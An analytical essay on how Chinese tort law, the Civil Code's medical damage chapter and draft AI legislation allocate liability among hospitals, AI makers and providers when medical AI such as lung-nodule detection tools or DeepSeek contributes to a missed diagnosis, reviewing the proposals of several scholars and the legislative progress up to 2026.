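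If the radiologist was also careless, the hospital and the maker must share the compensation. Liu and Zhang would divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm, as the Supreme People's Court's 2017 interpretation does. If the defect contributed 60%, a hospital that had paid in full would recover 300,000 yuan from the maker and bear the other 200,000 itself.

Liu and Zhang think Article 1223 is too hard on hospitals. When a careful doctor has accepted a defective AI's output, they would have the patient sue the maker directly, rather than collect from the hospital and leave the hospital to recover the money from the maker. If nobody can tell whether the defect or the doctor caused the harm, they would hold both the hospital and the maker liable, but would not let the patient sue the hospital alone. They argue that the maker profits as soon as it sells the product, while the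 hospital must use the machine for decades to get its money's worth. That argument does not apply to software that a hospital rents by the year.

The present rule seems better for patients, mainly because software companies can go out of business. If the maker of the chest-scan tool has closed, Article 1223 leaves the loss with the hospital, whereas Liu and Zhang's proposal would leave it with a patient who has cancer. The hospital chose the supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance before buying. Zheng also relies on a "one-stop" principle in his work on application liability, and he does not want developers to be the first party liable. His position is closer to Article 1223 than to Liu and Zhang's proposal.

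### When the hospital uses an unregistered language model

These rules are much less certain for a general language model. Wang and Zhou report that more than 830 Chinese hospitals had installed DeepSeek on their own systems by June 2025, including 445 tertiary hospitals, China's top level. The hospitals use it to explain medical reports, direct patients to departments, help with diagnosis and check records.

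Whether such a system is a medical device depends partly on its data. The regulator's 2021 principles define AI medical software as software that processes data from medical devices, such as CT images or heart traces, for a medical purpose, even if it also uses other material. Software that handles only patients' accounts of their symptoms or the written conclusions of reports falls outside the definition. DeepSeek would seem to be a device if it analysed the chest scan, but probably not if it only summarised the radiologist's report.

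Drawing on American guidance, Wang and Zhou add that software may not need regulation as a medical device if doctors can review the basis of its advice and do not rely mainly on it. They think DeepSeek mostly provides information while doctors make the decisions, so a misdiagnosis is more likely to lead to a claim for faulty treatment than to a product liability claim.

Their prediction is probably right, but reliance is an awkward test. Two doctors in the same hospital may use the same system very differently, and the hospital cannot know in advance how much its staff will come to depend on it. A hospital should not escape Article 1223 just because nobody registered software that needed registration, since the article refers to medical devices without limiting them to registered ones. Using an unregistered device could also support a presumption of fault under Article 1222, and Liu and Zhang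 would expressly add this to that article's list.

Suppose the radiologist did find the nodule and recommended another scan in six months. DeepSeek summarises the report for the patient's doctor and leaves out the recommendation. The doctor reads only the summary, and nobody orders the scan. DeepSeek probably does not count as a medical device here, so Article 1223 would not help the patient. But the patient has a strong claim against the hospital, because the doctor could have read the original report and failed to.

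A claim against DeepSeek's developer would be far harder. The developer released a general model, and the hospital or a contractor may have adapted it for medical records. Any of them might count as the producer of the final system. Zheng sees no need for a special open-source defence, so publishing the model freely would not by itself protect the developer. But the patient would still have to show that a general model was a defective product because it made this mistake in a hospital.

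Wang and Zhou say that DeepSeek is not responsible when individuals use it for medical advice, because it tells them that its answers are for reference only. Such a notice should count in the developer's favour, but it should not by itself decide whether the developer is liable. Weaver points out that a maker must design for uses it can reasonably foresee, whatever its advertising says. By 2025, it was easy to foresee that people would ask a popular chatbot about their health.

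Wang and Zhou found no Chinese judgment on medical AI software, so these arguments had not been tested in court when they wrote. A false report of a trial in Beijing had spread online, with a date, a court and a claim for 3 million yuan, and they use it as a hypothetical case. In the story, the AI company argues that misdiagnosis is a matter of statistical probability, and that under Article 1203 of the Civil Code the user is responsible if the plaintiff cannot prove a design defect. Article 1203 actually lets the injured person claim from either the producer or the seller, and it does not contain the rule the company cites. The hospital's position is weaker than the company's, because in the story 80% of its initial diagnoses relied on AI reports and doctors spent less than two minutes on average reviewing them.

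### The revision of the Product Quality Law

Zheng wants the legislature to prepare an AI Law and a revised Product Quality Law at the same time. China's market regulator published a draft revision of the Product Quality Law for comment in October 2023. Wang and Zhou still relied on the existing law in November 2025, and whether the revision has advanced since is unconfirmed.

The AI Law is also unfinished. Scholars had written several drafts by 2024, when Zheng contributed to a symposium, *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), but the editors noted that the law's aims, structure and specific rules were still in dispute. According to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the June issue of the Hong Kong journal 二十一世紀, China has committed to more research on AI legislation and will move towards drafting.

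Zheng links the two projects because the rules on product safety must match the rules on liability. An AI Law might, for example, require the maker of the chest-scan tool to monitor how the tool performs in hospitals. If the maker's defence under the Product Quality Law still depended only on what science could reveal on the day of release, the maker could neglect that monitoring and keep the defence.

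## Should high-risk medical AI carry liability without fault?

Under present law, the chest-scan patient bears the whole loss if nobody was careless and the tool had no defect. Zheng's proposal on application liability could change that. In a 2024 article in Law Review (法学评论), he argues that China's AI Law should match the basis of liability to the AI's level of risk, because a single rule for all AI would be too inflexible. High-risk AI would carry no-fault liability, limited-risk AI presumed fault, and low-risk AI ordinary fault liability.

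Zheng argues that the no-fault tier would compensate victims fully, share the risks of the technology fairly, and avoid conflicts within the rules on liability. The need for full compensation supports no-fault liability for medicine in general, because a patient whose cancer a radiologist missed without software needs the money just as much as the chest-scan patient. Fair sharing of risk is a better reason for treating AI differently. The maker earns money from the tool, the hospital saves time with it, and both can spread the cost of its errors over every scan.

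Consistency matters because a company can supply the same program as a product or as a service, and only the product clearly carries no-fault liability for defects. Zheng's application liability would cover both. In a hospital, though, no-fault liability would create a new inconsistency by treating patients differently depending on whether a doctor read their scans with AI or alone.

### Would medical AI count as high-risk?

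Zheng's abstract does not list high-risk uses. The closest guide is *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft law that Zheng helped write and that his group published in March 2024. Its category of "critical AI" includes AI with a significant impact on people's life, freedom or dignity. This would seem to cover a tool that looks for lung cancer but not a program that books appointments. The authorities would have to identify critical AI and announce the results, so hospitals would not have to guess which tools qualify.

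Medical AI is harder to classify by risk when a simple tool can do serious harm. In the earlier example, DeepSeek summarised a radiologist's report and left out the recommended follow-up scan. That patient may lose as much as one whose nodule the detection tool missed, even though summarising documents sounds like a low-risk use. Under Zheng's tiers, the first patient might have to prove fault while the second might not. The regulator would also have to choose the tier before anyone knew whether doctors would read the summary alongside the report or instead of it.

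### Is the hospital a provider or a user?

Zheng divides responsibility among the AI's developer, provider and user. He would not make the developer the first party liable, citing the principles of relief, one-stop compensation and risk. That makes sense for the chest-scan patient, who has never dealt with the engineers who trained the model and may be unable to identify them. For providers and users, he would define the liable party separately for products and services, but he does not place hospitals in either category in his abstract.

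The draft law defines a provider as anyone who provides AI products or services, and a user as anyone who uses them. A hospital that buys a detection tool for its radiologists is therefore a user, and the tool's supplier is the provider. If the hospital offers patients a chatbot that assesses their symptoms, the hospital looks like the provider and the patients are the users. A hospital that adapts DeepSeek on its own servers for its own doctors is harder to classify. It is arguably both provider and user, because no outside company has supplied the finished system. Many of the Chinese hospitals that have installed DeepSeek could be in this position.

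The answer would matter a great deal if only providers carried no-fault liability. A hospital would then be liable without fault for a system it had assembled itself but not for one it had bought. This is defensible, since a hospital that assembles its own system controls more of the risk. But the patient's claim would depend on a purchasing decision the patient knows nothing about.

### Can it stand beside the Civil Code's fault rule?

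Chinese law allows no-fault liability where a statute provides for it, so the AI Law could make an exception to the fault rule in Article 1218. Article 1223 already does this for defective medical devices. The legislature would still have to decide whether to keep the defence in Article 1224, which excuses a hospital when a condition was hard to diagnose given the medicine of the time. Keeping it would leave many patients with faint nodules with nothing from the new rule, while removing it could make a hospital owe compensation for a cancer that no hospital could have found.

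A no-fault rule could also penalise hospitals for adopting a tool that helps. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 patients a year have a nodule visible on their scan. Careful radiologists find 70 of them working alone and 80 with the tool, which points out 15 they would have overlooked but leads them to dismiss 5 they would have caught. Without the tool, the hospital misses 30 nodules and owes nothing, because nobody was careless. With the tool, it misses only 20, but would have to pay for all of them if the rule covered every miss.

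The tool made things worse for only 5 of those 20 patients. A fairer rule would compensate only those 5, but nobody can tell which they are. If the courts presumed causation, as Zheng proposes for claims over AI products, the hospital would pay for nearly all 20. A legislature could instead make the hospital pay each patient a quarter of their loss, which would cost it roughly the same as compensating 5 patients in full. Chinese courts already reduce compensation when medical care was only part of the cause, so this would be a smaller change than it may seem.

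Zheng does not settle any of this in his abstract on application liability. He neither mentions Article 1218 there nor proposes amending the medical damage chapter.

### The draft law he helped to write

Zheng's three tiers are stricter than the draft. Under Article 85 of the draft, the provider of critical AI is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. Providers of other AI are liable if they failed to meet their obligations under the law. Under Article 86, a user is liable only if at fault, however risky the AI. Outside product liability, which the draft leaves in place, nobody is liable without fault. Seven people drafted the text, so it may be a compromise rather than what Zheng thought best at the time.

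The draft would change little for the chest-scan patient's claim against the hospital. As a user, the hospital would be liable only for fault, and Article 86 gives way to other laws that have their own rule, such as the medical damage chapter. A claim against the supplier would become somewhat easier, because the patient would not need to argue about whether the software was a product or had a defect. The supplier could still avoid liability by proving that it had tested the tool, monitored it and warned its customers properly.

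If the hospital counted as the provider, the two laws would conflict. Other laws override Article 85 only on limits to compensation, so a hospital that had built its own critical AI would have to prove that it was not at fault. Under Article 1218, the patient would have to prove the hospital's fault. The drafters do not say which rule would take priority. They require developers and providers, but not users, to keep logs. The supplier would have to keep records, but nothing would require a hospital that only used the AI to record how long the radiologist spent looking at the scan.

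The draft treats open-source software more leniently than Zheng's own work does. Zhang and colleagues exclude free and open-source AI from the law altogether, whereas Zheng sees no need for a separate open-source defence in product liability. The exclusion might protect the developer of a free model that a hospital downloads, but it should not protect a contractor who charges the hospital for a system built on that model.

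Zheng's contribution to the 2024 symposium on the AI Law suggests how he might deal with the conflict over hospitals. He expects the law to be broad rather than detailed, and warns against relying on one statute for every problem. He thinks the AI Law should answer major questions, such as who is liable, but leave gaps for later laws on particular uses of AI. He wants clauses reading "where the law provides otherwise" to apply to the rights, duties and liabilities of developers, providers and users. He mentions medical AI among the nine settings for which the draft has special provisions.

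With such a clause, the AI Law could set no-fault liability as the general rule for high-risk AI, and a medical law could depart from it. But the Civil Code's medical damage chapter already departs from that rule. If the clause covered existing laws, hospitals would stay under the fault rule until the legislature amended that chapter, and the no-fault tier would apply only to their suppliers. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a government-backed research academy who also worked on the draft, argues more explicitly in the same symposium that a health-sector law, rather than the AI Law, should allocate liability for medical AI.

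### The objections

Three later writers, Xu Rongling, Hong Wu and Liu Ruishuang, object to liability of this kind. Their arguments apply to Zheng's proposal, although Xu does not name him in the abstract or introduction of the relevant article, Hong Wu does not name him in an abstract, and Liu neither names nor cites him.

Xu (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, argues that basing tort liability on risk tiers confuses administrative law with tort law. The tiers come from the European Union's AI regulation, under which officials decide how closely to supervise each kind of system. Xu thinks Chinese tort law should instead start from the infringed right. Xu would leave risks to the public interest mainly to administrative law, with a few general provisions in tort law for new kinds of risk. Xu also criticizes the expert drafts of the AI Law for leaning towards the European approach without explaining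 how the two bodies of law would fit together.

The summarising tool shows why this objection has some force. A regulator classifies a tool by what it might do to thousands of patients, while a court has to decide a case about one patient. But regulation and tort law already overlap in medicine. Under Article 1222 a court presumes fault when a hospital breaks administrative rules, and Article 1223 depends on whether a product is a medical device. Zheng also argues that matching liability to risk fits the general principles of tort law. This at least partly answers the objection, although Xu's complaint about the drafts still stands.

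Hong Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, accepts that AI can be dangerous but denies that calling an activity "high-risk" alone justifies strict liability. Wu prefers fault as the general rule because it lets a court examine what each party did, and would not extend presumptions of fault very far. To help victims, Wu relies on transparency duties and on rules that make the other side disclose evidence.

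Zheng offers reasons for the no-fault tier beyond the label, so Wu's objection does not defeat it outright. But those reasons have to justify treating AI differently from other medical care, which is hard when the AI reduces the number of missed cancers, as in the invented figures above. Disclosure would also solve many of the patient's practical problems, because the patient could learn which version of the tool read the scan, what it reported and how often it had failed on similar images. But disclosure cannot compensate a patient when the records show that everyone acted properly.

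Liu Ruishuang takes a position between Wu's and Zheng's. Liu would keep the existing rules for a detection tool whose results a radiologist checks. For highly autonomous AI, Liu would presume that its operators were at fault unless they proved that they had met their legal duties and that the system met a "rational AI" standard. A system could meet that standard if it outperformed the human techniques available at the time, was more cost-effective and showed no obvious risk of escaping control.

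Liu opposes no-fault liability mainly because the public would bear its cost through insurance and higher prices, and because it would discourage innovation. The cost is real, but without compensation it falls on the few patients whom the AI harms. Another scholar, Hu Qiaoli, would impose no-fault liability for AI that the law bans. In reply, Liu rejects matching liability to risk levels and argues that a hospital using banned AI has broken the law, so a court can already presume fault under Article 1222. Liu claims that this protects patients better. That seems wrong for compensation, because a defendant can rebut a presumption of fault but cannot escape no-fault liability by proving care. However, presumed fault may give hospitals a stronger reason to keep good records, since the records could win them the case.

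In *中國人工智能立法*, Sun Xiaoxia also calls for strict liability and real-time monitoring in fields where lives are at stake, including medicine and driving. Sun nevertheless criticises fixed labels such as "high-risk" because they miss how AI changes as it develops, and argues that the law should ask whether a system's abilities and judgement both suit the task.

### Insurance and compensation funds

Zheng proposes neither insurance nor a compensation fund in his abstracts on application liability and product liability. Weaver proposed the insurance and reserve funds in Zheng's 2019 translation. The draft law encourages developers and providers to buy insurance but does not require it. Under its Article 91, an injured person could claim directly from the insurer of the provider or user, and the party at fault would pay whatever the policy did not cover. If a court awarded the chest-scan patient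 500,000 yuan and the supplier's policy paid 300,000, the supplier would owe the other 200,000. The patient would still get the insurance money if the supplier had since closed, provided that it had bought a policy.

Insurers could also make AI safer. The draft would let them inspect the systems they insure and recommend improvements. If the company neglected safety, they could raise the premium or end the contract. For lung-nodule tools, an insurer with many hospital customers might notice a rise in missed cancers before any one hospital did.

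Liu considers going further for harm that nobody could foresee or control. Liu compares such harm to force majeure, an outside event that excuses a party from liability, but accepts that the patient should not bear the whole loss when someone else chose to use the AI. Liu mentions New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme and the American fund for children injured by vaccines as possible models. Such a scheme would bring Liu closer to Zheng than their disagreement over fault suggests, because patients could be paid without proving that anyone was careless. The cost would fall on everyone who paid into the scheme rather than on the hospital or supplier involved.

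A fund would also have to decide which harms AI had caused. This is harder for a missed cancer, which was there before the software ran, than for a vaccine injury, which follows an identifiable injection. If the fund compensated every delayed diagnosis that involved AI, it would face the same difficulty as the hospital with 20 missed nodules.

### Where Chinese legislation stands

In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to prepare a draft AI Law for the legislature. Caixin (2026) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* that China still had no national AI statute more than three years later. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law. The commission's spokesman had made a similar promise that summer, according to 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. Scholars at Zhejiang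 University published their own proposed text in October.

The official who spoke in November also promised faster legislation on important uses of AI, which is close to the division of work that Zheng recommended in 2024. Legislation on self-driving cars is further along than legislation on medical AI. People's Daily (2026) reports in *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议审议多部法律草案和报告* that in August 2026 the government sent the legislature a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that would introduce a safety regime for self-driving cars. Xinhua's account of the same session lists no bill on AI in general or on liability for medical AI. The health bill at the session was a Medical Security Law, which covers matters such as health insurance funds and reimbursement for treatment away from home.
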